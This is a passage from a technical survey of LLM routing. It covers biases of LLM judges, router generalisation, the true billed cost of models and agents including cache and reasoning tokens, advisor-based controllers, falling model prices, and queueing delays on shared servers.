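Judges also favor their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it, out of a possible seven. All eight models showed this bias, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed the most, at 2.94 places. Showing the names barely changed the result, so the judges were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning. A judge from outside the pool is safer, because a company that uses its strong model as the judge may overstate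 what routing loses, and one that uses its cheap model may miss a real loss.

Other biases have changed over time. Lukassen and colleagues altered something irrelevant and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they just repeated the prompt. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two judges from 2024, but at most 6% for five judges from 2026. The newer judges still reacted to an emotional tone and invented citations, and they marked down a better answer when the researchers padded it. Norman and colleagues found that one recent judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, still clearly favored answers in one position, although its verdicts were highly repeatable.

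The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their judges, but Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Longer medical answers may also be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated padding from useful detail and found that most of its five models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete.

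Comparing a judge's grades with an answer key can show how far the judge distorts the case for routing. Garg and Sagtani (2026) made this comparison in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, using two multiple-choice tests and the smallest and largest of four Gemma 4 models.

| Test | Graded by | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain from the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
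| MMLU | answer key | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA (medical exams) | judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA | answer key | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

On MMLU, a company relying on the judge would miss almost half of the quality it loses by using the smallest model. On MedQA, it would overestimate the loss, because the judge gave full marks to some confidently written answers that ended in the wrong choice. Two other factors also contributed to the differences. A token limit cut off 65% of the MMLU answers, and the key-based scores leave out answers from which the researchers' program could not extract a choice.

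A judge's mistakes do the most damage when they differ between the two systems. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A strong model with a true accuracy of 90% gets a score of

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 84%,

and a routed system with a true accuracy of 85% gets 81%. The five-point loss looks like three. But if the judge accepts 60% of the routed system's wrong answers, perhaps because the cheap model writes more persuasively, that system scores 85.5% and appears better than the strong model. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that this holds generally: equal error rates only shrink a difference, while unequal ones can reverse it.

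*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for such errors using the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers. In the example with equal error rates, the routed system's corrected accuracy is (0.81 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 85%. A company comparing two systems should estimate these rates separately for each system, using human-graded answers.

Even an accurate grade may not predict what users do. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, compared offline scores with real outcomes for 183 changes from an archive of the website Upworthy's experiments. The relationship was so weak that a cautious decision rule would have sent every change to a live test with users.

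### When queries or models change

A router that passes a careful test can still fail later, because it learned from past queries to a particular set of models. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, trained routers on two collections of benchmarks, each time leaving out one benchmark to test on. They scored each router by its accuracy minus a penalty for cost. A nearest-neighbour router scored 0.662 on one collection and 0.753 on the other, no better than the best single model, which scored 0.662 and 0.758.

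The cause was how the router finds similar queries. Normally, more than 95% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own benchmark. When that benchmark was missing, around 80% came from one other benchmark with a similar topic or format, and that benchmark was often a poor guide to which model would do well. Representing each query by a language model's internal activity instead of an ordinary embedding raised the scores to 0.701 and 0.773.

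How much accuracy a router loses depends on how unfamiliar the new queries are. The router in *LLM Router* (2026) lost only 0.74 points when trained on science subjects and tested on humanities and social sciences. It lost 11.43 points when its training data excluded all questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. *SeLMRoute* (2026) compared several ways of representing queries, and all of them led to less accurate routing on datasets missing from training.

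Model updates cause a similar problem. According to *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026), each new release can make the best routing settings outdated within months. As Elbakoury and colleagues note, a provider can also change a model without changing its name, and the router then relies on a record of the old version.

A company may not notice any of this, because when the router sends a query to the cheap model, nobody sees how the strong model would have answered. Schultzberg describes the same problem in companies that release software changes based only on offline scores, and recommends live tests on a random sample of those changes. A company could similarly test a router by sending a random sample of queries to both models and grading both answers. At 4.8 cents per ordinary query, 6,200 extra answers from Fable 5.2 would cost about $300, plus the cost of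 grading.

### The unequal cost of routing errors

A router can err by sending a query to a cheap model that fails, or to a stronger, more expensive model when the cheap one would have succeeded. If a right answer is worth a dollar, as in the theory section, one failed answer costs as much as 28 unnecessary calls to Fable 5.2 in place of Sonnet 5.5. Unnecessary calls are harder to notice because the answers are still good and the only sign is a higher bill.

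Developers who train a router just to pick the right model as often as possible ignore this difference. Garg and Sagtani trained three routers on general instructions, for which the smallest of their four models was the right choice 79% of the time. All three learned to pick it almost every time. In 3,000 test queries, one router chose too small a model 621 times and too large a model once. Its accuracy was 79%, but a version trained on random numbers instead of features of the query did equally well. On medical questions the share of right choices fell from 79% to 39%, because the smallest model was adequate less often. When the researchers gave rare choices more weight in training, the router's accuracy fell to 42%, but it identified 55% of the queries that needed the largest model.

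Elbakoury and colleagues suggest training a router to minimise

cost + γ × shortfall in quality,

where the shortfall is how far the chosen model falls below the required quality, and γ (gamma) is the price of a unit of shortfall. The penalty applies only to the first kind of error, but it may be too small to change the choice. Suppose the required quality is 0.950, a cheap model offers 0.949 for $0.0006, and a strong model offers 0.950 for $0.015. With γ at $2, the cheap model's total is $0.0026, so the router still picks it. If the company can't accept any shortfall on certain queries, it needs a fixed rule that overrides the router. Such rules can also matter for safety, because sorting by apparent difficulty can send sensitive requests to models with weaker safeguards.

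## Billing studies: what a query or task really costs

Most routing studies calculate savings by multiplying list prices by token counts, and some use the same count for every model. A real bill also includes hidden reasoning, failed attempts and text the system resends with every call. Studies of whole bills have found that these items can change which model is cheaper.

### From the price of a token to the cost of a finished task

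A call to a model can involve five kinds of token. If p is the price of an input token and P the price of an output token, then

cost of a call = p × (F + 1.25W + 0.1R) + P × (V + H).

F is the number of fresh input tokens, W the number the provider writes to the prompt cache, and R the number it rereads from the cache. V is the number of visible output tokens and H the number of hidden reasoning tokens. The multipliers 1.25 and 0.1 are Anthropic's usual rates. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) checked a formula of this kind against the bills of coding agents. The formula's estimate was within about 1% of the bill for the typical run, though 8.7% of total spending remained unexplained.

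Suppose a coding agent runs one step on a model that charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. It reads 40,000 tokens from the cache, adds 2,000 to the cache, processes 500 uncached input tokens and writes 1,500 output tokens, of which 1,200 are hidden reasoning. The step costs 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 1.5 = 2.9 cents, and the reasoning accounts for about two fifths of that.

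The cost of a task is the sum over all its calls, including the router, the checks and the retries. Because some tasks fail, many billing studies report

cost per successful task = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) measured this for three models on the 30 problems of a 2026 mathematics competition. Sonnet 5 answered each problem five times, and the other two models answered each problem once.

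| Model | Right answers | Cost per call | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |

Terra has by far the lowest cost per right answer, but Fable solved two more of the thirty problems for an extra 19.3 cents per problem. If that difference in accuracy is real, and not luck on a short test, Fable is worth its price to anyone who values a right answer at more than about $2.90. Cost per success is a good measure when the organisation can recognise a failure and try again. When wrong answers go out unnoticed, the λ rule is better because it also includes the value of the answers that the cheaper model gets wrong.

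### Why a low list price can mislead

Models split text differently, and they also vary in the length of their answers and especially their reasoning. *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work from images, lists the token counts and total costs of current models on the same 1,378 items. The token counts in the table are averages per item.

| Model | Output price per million | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Cost of the whole test |
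|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | $0.50 | 1,289 | 1,460 | $1.30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 1,020 | 751 | $0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.60 | 527 | 677 | $0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | 1,170 | 482 | $1.18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1.20 | 786 | 4,903 | $8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $2.50 | 1,333 | 0 | $0.73 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna have the same output price, but DeepSeek reasoned ten times as long and cost seven times as much. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's output price is five times that of GPT-6 Luna, but Gemini cost only four cents more in total because it did no reasoning. The same items came to 527 input tokens on Gemma and 1,333 on Gemini.

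Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, counted how often such differences change which of two models is cheaper. The team includes FrugalGPT's three inventors. They ran eight models on 11,872 questions from nine sets and compared each model's total cost with its list price, which they calculated by adding the input and output prices.

| Model | List price (input + output) | Actual cost |
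|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | $23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $643 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $290 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $1,169 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $527 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $768 |

Eight models form 28 pairs, which gives 252 comparisons over the nine sets. The model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of these comparisons (21.8%). In a second version of the study, with 12 sets that include work by agents, Chen and colleagues found such reversals in 32% of comparisons.

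Hidden reasoning caused most of the reversals. Gemini 3 Flash used 209 million reasoning tokens on the nine sets and Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million. On one competition problem that both Flash and GPT-5.2 solved, Flash used 11,749 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 used 461, so Flash cost 2.5 times as much. When Chen and colleagues set the price of reasoning tokens to zero, the average number of reversals per set fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

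The largest reversal in the study is 28-fold, between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on academic questions. But Haiku ran with its reasoning switched off, so it was doing a different job, probably less accurately. Haiku accounts for 25 of the 55 reversals. Among the seven models that did reason, the published costs show 30 reversals in 189 comparisons, or 16%, and the largest was about ninefold. The study also doesn't account for whether the answers were right, so it can't show which model was the better buy.

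A model's cost also varies from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 competition problems. On average, the run with the most reasoning used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the run with the least, and in the worst case 9.7 times as many. In Moon's test, a single call to Fable 5 cost $1.99, almost a third of the bill for all thirty problems.

This randomness makes it hard to keep each query within a budget, but it is less of a problem for routing, because the λ rule uses only the expected cost of a query on each model. An organisation can estimate average costs by running every model on a sample of its own queries, which also reveals most price reversals. Predicting which queries will be expensive is harder. A nearest-neighbour predictor reduced the average error by only 23% compared with always guessing the model's mean cost, and for Gemini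 3.1 Pro its predictions were almost unrelated to the actual costs.

### Switchcraft: a router that uses measured costs

In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), mostly from Microsoft, built a router around such measurements. They focused on *tool calls*, the structured commands an agent uses to look up a price or place an order. A tool call has to be exactly right, because writing "sell" instead of "buy" reverses what the user wanted.

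The researchers collected about 97,000 requests from five public test sets and ran each one on eight models. A program compared every tool call with the correct one. An existing grading program rejected many correct calls, for example because the items in a list were in a different order. On one test set it gave GPT-5.3-chat 0%, while the researchers' own version gave it 53%. A router trained on the existing program's grades would mostly have learned that program's mistakes.

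For each new request, Switchcraft works in three stages:

1. A small text classifier with 67 million weights estimates each model's chance of getting the call right.
2. If all eight models will probably fail, the router returns the request to the agent without calling any of them.
3. Otherwise it picks the model with the lowest *measured* average cost among those whose chance of success exceeds a threshold. If none does, it picks the model most likely to succeed.

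The table gives results on 9,746 requests that the router had not seen.

| System | List price (input / output) | Cost per million requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15.00 | $11,330 | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | $1.75 / $14.00 | $6,620 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.75 / $4.50 | $3,330 | 72.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | $0.60 / $3.00 | $1,610 | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $1,280 | 72.3% |
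| GPT-5.4-nano | $0.20 / $1.25 | $950 | 70.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | $290 | 67.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | $0.05 / $0.15 | $350 | 64.9% |
| Random choice | – | $2,950 | 66.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour router | – | $3,000 | 76.5% |
| Switchcraft | – | $2,750 | 78.3% |
| Oracle | – | $400 | 85.7% |

Qwen has the lowest list price and GPT-5-nano the second lowest, but Qwen cost 23% more per request, which made GPT-5-nano the cheapest model to run. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to Qwen using more tokens. Most of the extra tokens must have been input, because the two models have the same input price and Qwen's input, about 86% of its cost, cost more than GPT-5-nano's input and output combined. Qwen's tokenizer, or the way its provider formats tool descriptions, probably produces more tokens from the same request. A router that ranked these two models by list price would favor Qwen, which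 was both more expensive and less accurate.

Switchcraft was 2.6 points more accurate than GPT-5.3-chat, the best single model, and cost 59% less. Part of the saving comes from the 9% of requests that it returned unanswered, which count as wrong but cost nothing. If the agent then sent all of these requests to GPT-5.3-chat at that model's average price, the saving would fall to about 49%, and accuracy could rise slightly. Running all eight models on the training requests cost about $2,300, which the savings would cover after about 600,000 requests.

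Switchcraft's advantage over simpler routers was smaller. It disappeared on a sixth test set that the researchers had kept out of training, where a nearest-neighbour router was just as accurate. Both routers were still slightly more accurate than any single model, and Switchcraft cost less than a fifth as much as GPT-5.3-chat. But on this set Switchcraft recognised only 3% of the requests that no model could answer, compared with 57% on the other five.

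A few expensive requests also accounted for most of the spending, which average costs don't show. Switchcraft sent 6% of requests to GPT-5.4, and these accounted for 73% of its spending. Long conversations made up 1.5% of requests and 69% of the spending. An organisation with similar traffic could save more by choosing models better for its long conversations than for all its other requests.

### What agents pay for

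Agents routinely produce long conversations because they send the model their instructions, the task and everything they have read so far at every step. Smith (2026) reports in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* that coding agents use about a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code, mostly as input. Much of that input comes from the prompt cache at a discount, so the token count is a poor guide to the bill.

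Weinberger and Hozez showed this with tools that shorten what an agent reads, such as the output of searches and test runs. In their main experiment, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran 2,908 times on 103 tasks. It worked on each task with and without the tools, in random order, starting from identical copies of the code. The most aggressive tool removed 38.4% of the text that the agent's commands produced, but the average bill rose by 6.8%.

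One reason is that this text accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it would save at most 1.3% of the bill if nothing else changed. Three quarters of the bill was for Claude Code's own standing instructions and tool descriptions, which users can't shorten.

Some agents also searched again or took extra steps to find what the tool had removed. If an agent has 50,000 tokens in its cache, rereading them in one extra step costs as much as 5,000 fresh input tokens. Removing a token at the start of a typical run of four or five steps saves one cache write and three or four cache reads, which together cost about 1.6 times the normal input price. One extra step therefore cancels the saving from removing about 3,100 tokens.

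What makes up the bill differs from one agent to another. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, made 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five software repairs. Output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, and fresh input was another 13% of the cost. In Weinberger and Hozez's runs, writing to and reading from the cache made up about 80% of the bill. The two studies used different models, prices and agents, so an organisation has to break down its own bill before deciding what to cut.

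Switching models changes the price of every token, including the standing instructions that compression tools can't shorten. But the new model can't use the old model's cache. Suppose a strong model costs $5 per million input tokens and a cheap one costs $1, and the conversation so far has 100,000 tokens. The strong model can read them from its cache at a tenth of its input price, for 5 cents. The cheap model has to read them at full price, for 10 cents, so the input for this step costs twice as much.

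The cheap model costs more at first but becomes cheaper overall if it continues the conversation. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on each model, and each step produces 1,000 tokens, the strong model costs 7.5 cents a step. The cheap model costs 13 cents for its first step, including its cache-writing surcharge, and 1.5 cents for each later step. Its total cost is slightly lower than the strong model's after two steps and much lower after ten.

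Switching back can wipe out these savings. If the strong model's five-minute cache has expired by then, the 100,000 tokens have to be written to the cache again, which costs 62.5 cents. A router for agents should include the cost of switching back, and avoid switching briefly to a cheap model unless that saves the strong model a lot of output.

Switching to the cheap model lowers the input cost of the next step only if the cheap model's normal input price is below the strong model's cached price. This is true of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.3-chat, because GPT-5-nano's normal price is a thirty-fifth of the larger model's, while OpenAI's 90% cache discount reduces the larger model's price only to a tenth. That may explain why frequent switching did little harm when Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the cost of recorded conversations with a separate cache for each model. Staying with the current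 model for as long as it seemed adequate cost 7.3% more than choosing afresh at every turn, at similar accuracy. Choosing once, at the first turn, cost 19% less than choosing at every turn but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

### Asking a stronger model for advice

A system can also use the cheap model for the task itself and call the strong one only for advice. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIA, a controller that learns when this advice is worth its cost. Gemini 3 Flash did the work at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro advised it at high effort.

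ARIA can call the advisor at three moments: before the agent's next step, when its progress stalls, and just before it delivers the result. It decides based on how far the work has gone, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the agent has already received advice, which together distinguish only 24 situations. During training, ARIA tries both calling and not calling the advisor. Each task is scored 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a small penalty for each consultation. For each situation, ARIA then keeps the option with the higher average score. It never uses the cheap model's stated confidence, because models often fail to detect their own mistakes.

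The researchers tested ARIA on 50 software repairs from SWE-bench and repeated the test three times, with at most four consultations per task. The last column shows how many repairs a random mix of Flash and Pro would complete at the same cost.

| System | Repairs completed | Cost | Random mix at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 18.0% | $11.48 | – |
| Pro alone | 62.0% | $45.90 | – |
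| RouteLLM | 30.0% | $25.03 | 35.3% |
| FrugalGPT | 31.3% | $22.61 | 32.2% |
| AutoMix | 52.0% | $59.68 | – |
| Advice at random moments | 28.0% | $17.33 | 25.5% |
| Advice by a fixed rule | 41.3% | $21.50 | 30.8% |
| ARIA | 48.0% | $22.09 | 31.6% |

RouteLLM and FrugalGPT did no better than random mixing. RouteLLM chooses a model before the work begins, when little in the task description shows where the agent will get stuck. AutoMix cost more than using Pro for everything, because a cascade incurs the cost of every step before it can reject an agent's finished work. ARIA's cost per completed repair was 38% lower than Pro's and 28% lower than Flash's.

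The timing of the advice mattered more than the amount. ARIA and the random schedule consulted Pro about equally often, 2.8 and 2.5 times per task, but ARIA's repair completion rate was 20 percentage points higher. When Flash controlled the consultations, it averaged only 0.4 per task, usually late, and completed 29.3% of repairs.

ARIA's advantage was smaller where tasks had less in common. On Terminal-Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks, it completed 34.7%, the same as the fixed rule, at 9% lower cost, while Pro completed 51.3%. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service conversations, ARIA succeeded in 93.3% of cases for $7.77, and Pro in 98.3% for $22.50. ARIA learned from tasks of the same kind in every test, but on SWE-bench it still scored 14 points below Pro. In over half of its remaining failures there, Flash received relevant advice and did not follow it.

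Systems with several cooperating agents multiply these costs because each agent also reads what the others have written. *MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives each query a budget in dollars and builds the team one agent at a time. After each agent finishes, the router subtracts its actual cost, rules out any model that costs more than the money left, and limits the length of the next answer. In the paper's tests, MeterRouter was about as accurate as the strongest multi-agent system and cost 82% less than the strongest competing router for such systems.

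### Buying less reasoning from the same model

An organisation can also save money by keeping the same model and lowering its reasoning effort. It can treat each effort level as a separate option in the λ rule and so compare a strong model at low effort with a cheaper model at high effort.

In Smékal's experiment, the typical run of Kimi K3 cost 11.7 cents at the lowest of three effort levels and 56.1 cents at the highest. The agent completed 2,390 of the 2,475 runs in the main analysis. Even if all 85 failures had occurred at low effort, it would have succeeded there about 90% of the time, so spending nearly five times as much raised the success rate by at most about 10 percentage points. But the model could already do these five tasks, and extra reasoning may be worth much more on tasks near the limit of its ability.

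Clearer instructions also reduced the cost. When Smékal replaced a full description of the task with a short account of what the user wanted, the cost rose by 30% on average, with no measurable change in the success rate. The increase was largest at low effort. From one trial run costing 11 cents, Smékal could predict the cost of a new task at other effort levels and with other descriptions, typically to within 36%.

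Default settings can make comparisons between models unfair. According to Moon, GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 default to high. Some of the price difference in the mathematics test above may therefore come from the effort settings. In a small trial on five of the problems, GPT-5.4-mini solved four at both low and high effort, but high effort cost four times as much. Five problems are too few to show that the extra reasoning was useless, but an organisation can easily repeat such a test on its own work before it builds a router.

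### What falling prices do to the case for routing

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In the full report, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023.

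How fast the price falls depends heavily on the test. In Roodman and Bye's example, scoring 75% on graduate-level science questions cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold a year on another.

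If all prices fell equally, routing would still save the same percentage of the bill, but each percentage point would be worth less money. Suppose a company handles a million requests a month and saves $3,875 a month by routing, as with Switchcraft. At a constant rate it would save $46,500 a year. If the savings shrink 13-fold every year, their total over all future years is only

$46,500 / ln 13 ≈ $18,000.

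Engineers' salaries don't fall at the same rate as model prices, so a $30,000 routing project that would pay for itself in eight months at constant model prices would never recover its cost as those prices fall.

Lower prices also make the strong model a better choice for the same work. In the theory section's example, where a right answer is worth a dollar, the strong model had to raise the chance of success by 3.6 percentage points to justify its higher price. If both prices fell 13-fold, 0.28 points would be enough. At those prices, many organisations could use the strong model for everything and lose little.

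However, prices don't all fall at the same rate. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the list prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years while those of top models showed no steady decline, though the trends fit the data poorly. A widening price gap would favor routing. A move to harder work would too, because a company that moves from simple queries to agents that run for hours may have a larger bill than before.

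The fall in prices helps only organisations that change models. Switchcraft cut costs by a factor of about 2.4, and prices fall by that much in roughly four months on average. When Agarwal and colleagues ran the newer GPT-6 Luna on the same requests, it cost less than a sixth as much as their router and was 4.5 points less accurate. On 32% of the requests, it was the cheapest model that answered correctly, so adding it to the pool would probably have reduced the router's costs further. An organisation with a limited budget for this work should therefore test new cheap models first, then check whether a router still saves enough to be worth maintaining.

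## Serving experiments: waiting times and limited capacity

Two models with similar accuracy and cost can have very different response times. On τ²-Bench, which tests tasks that need tools, Li and colleagues found similar accuracy and cost for Qwen3-Thinking and GLM-4.6, but estimated response times of 262.1 seconds for Qwen3-Thinking and 32.4 seconds for GLM-4.6. A router that considers only price and accuracy could therefore choose Qwen3-Thinking even though GLM-4.6 is about eight times as fast.

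These figures are only indicative, because Li and colleagues calculated them from token counts and the speeds OpenRouter reported in January 2026 rather than timing the models themselves. This method treats a model's speed as fixed, but in practice speed depends on how many other requests the same machines are handling.

### How a queue builds up

Suppose a server handles one request at a time and can complete 10 a second on average. If requests arrive at random and most are short but a few are long, a standard formula gives the average time from a request's arrival to its completion:

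mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate).

| Requests per second | Capacity in use | Mean time per request | Total time added by one more request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.25 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 seconds | 40 seconds |

Raising the traffic from 9 to 9.5 requests a second, an increase of less than 6%, doubles the mean time. At 10 a second, the queue grows without limit.

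The last column is capacity / (capacity − arrival rate)². At 9 requests a second, one more request takes a second and adds a total of nine seconds to other people's waits. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) calls the cost of this extra waiting a *congestion price*, and weighs it and the model's fee against the benefit of calling the model. If a second of waiting costs a tenth of a cent, the congestion price at 9 requests a second is one cent, while an ordinary query to a cheap model costs 0.06 cents at list price.

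### Servers that process requests together

Real servers work on many requests at once, because one reading of the model's weights from memory can serve every request in progress. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, express the amount of data read for each token of a request as

W / n + K,

where W is the size of the weights, n is the number of requests sharing the reading, and K is the stored processing of that request's own text. With 14 gigabytes of weights and half a gigabyte of stored text, a request on its own needs 14.5 gigabytes per token. If 28 requests share the weights, each needs only one gigabyte.

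A busy server therefore produces far more tokens in total, while each request slows down less than it would in a simple queue. Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues (2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips in *Cluster, Route, Escalate*. When they increased the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 32, the time per output token of a small model, Gemma4-E4B, rose by only 34–39%. At that speed, 32 requests together receive about 23 times as many tokens per second as a single request.

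The larger Gemma4-26B slowed down much more, and its time per token nearly tripled on one chip. It is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Different requests need different weights, so a full batch has to read more of them. The two models were about equally fast with a single request, so a test on idle machines would have missed that the larger one took about twice as long per token with 32 requests.

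Batching also changes when users wait. Patel, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Delay*, consider a server that divides its capacity equally among up to k requests and makes the rest queue. The mean wait before processing starts is

(arrival rate / capacity)ᵏ / (capacity − arrival rate).

With a capacity of 10 requests a second and 9 arrivals a second, the mean wait before processing is 0.9 seconds if k is 1 but only 0.07 seconds if k is 25. The mean time to completion is one second in both cases, because requests in progress slow one another down. With the larger k, users see the first token sooner, but the rest arrive more slowly. At 9.5 arrivals a second, the wait before processing rises to 0.55 seconds even with k at 25.

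When Patel and colleagues measured a small model on one of Nvidia's H100 chips, the delays closely followed the formula with k set to 25. But the formula assumes that even a lone request can use the server's full capacity. On a real server it can't, so the first few extra requests slow everyone down less than the formula predicts.

### Overloading the cheap model

A router that doesn't account for load can create a queue at one model while another has spare capacity. Suppose a company receives 12 queries a second and has a cheap model and a strong model, each of which can handle 10 a second. The router classifies 80% of the queries as easy and sends them to the cheap model. By the simple queue formula, those 9.6 queries a second take 2.5 seconds each on average, while the strong model answers the others in 0.13 seconds. If the router sent only 60% of queries to the cheap model, the average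 over all queries would fall from 2 seconds to 0.3. Answers might also improve, because more of them would come from the strong model.

Cascades are especially prone to this problem because every query goes to the cheap model first. *RouterWise* (2026) describes a test on four A100 chips with 50 to 80 requests a second. With FrugalGPT's cascade, the cheapest model's queue filled almost immediately, and with RouteLLM, the most-used model became a bottleneck. The researchers had tuned both systems to match the answer quality of their own system, which decides jointly how to divide the chips among models and how to route queries. That system met its targets for the average time to first token at up to 70 requests a second and missed by about 100 milliseconds at 80.

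Bursts of requests can also overwhelm a small group of servers. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) simulated 25 H100 chips, with two reserved for short requests. One router compressed borderline requests to fit those two chips, and overwhelmed the chips whenever several requests arrived together. The slowest 1% of requests waited at least 534 milliseconds for their first token, compared with 292 milliseconds when a router spread requests at random over all 25 chips. Random assignment is risky too, because short requests share chips with long ones and a change in traffic can slow them unpredictably.

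Routers can avoid much of this congestion by taking current load into account. In *HW-Router* (2026), two routers with fixed cost estimates took about 40 seconds to reach a quality level that a load-aware router reached in 16. *RouteBalance* (2026) compared its load-aware router with many settings of other methods, including Avengers-Pro, which ignores load. At equal quality, the load-aware router cut response time by a median of 23% at 12 requests a second and 60% at 42.

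### Predicting the wait before choosing a model

*Mind the Delay* shows how a router can estimate the wait at each model before it sends a query. Patel and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models on four H100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers.

| Model | Chips | Output price per million tokens | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | $0.17 | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | $0.29 | 79% |
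| Qwen3-32B | 2 | $0.64 | 90% |

The queries came from four collections whose prompts and answers differed in length: short instructions with short answers, short-answer questions about long documents, long government reports with long summaries, and short prompts for long stories. The researchers simulated the arrival times, but the models processed the queries on real hardware.

The router predicts the time to first token at each model as follows:

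1. After every round of token generation, each server reports which requests are waiting or in progress and how much of each prompt it still has to process.
2. A small predictor estimates how long the answers will be.
3. The router simulates the server's scheduling rules to work out which tokens the server will process in each round, until the new query would receive its first token.
4. It estimates the duration of each round from the number of tokens and the length of the text behind them, then adds up the durations.

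On the smallest model, these predictions were off by about 5% on average. A simpler estimate, which divides the number of remaining prompt tokens by the server's usual processing speed, was off by 85%. That estimate doesn't explicitly account for answers in progress, which compete with new prompts for the same chip. The full prediction takes about 0.1 milliseconds to compute.

Each query has a time limit for its first token. The router discards the models that it predicts will miss the limit and applies the λ rule to the others. If none can meet the limit, it picks the fastest model.

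Patel and colleagues scored each router by the average quality of its answers minus λ times their cost, counting late answers as zero. Their router scored 63% higher on average than two routers with rougher estimates of waiting time, one of them RouteBalance. Its average lead over the best of seven alternatives at each arrival rate was 30.5%. One of the seven ignored load, so the average lead over that router was at least as large.

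The router that ignored load kept sending nearly the same share of queries to each model as traffic grew, and missed more and more time limits. A rule that always chose the server with the fewest requests met most time limits by relying heavily on the smallest and least accurate model. The new router also used that model more as traffic grew, but it called the larger ones whenever they could respond in time.

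It kept its lead when traffic came in bursts of three or six times the normal rate. Load information that was 0.4 seconds old made little difference, but a one-second delay lowered the score by 7%. In light traffic, the simpler estimate of waiting time worked about as well, so an organisation with plenty of spare capacity doesn't need the full simulation.

The time limits probably make the gains look larger than they would be in ordinary chat. The limits were about 0.16 seconds for a short prompt and 0.19 seconds for a 10,000-token prompt, whereas the usual target for chat is half a second to two seconds. An answer that started even a few milliseconds late counted as worthless. The limits covered only the first token, so the scores don't measure how long users waited for complete answers.

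The method requires access to the servers' internal state. A customer who rents models can only use recent response times, as one of the seven alternatives did, and these become a poor guide when the load changes.

### Time per token or time per request?

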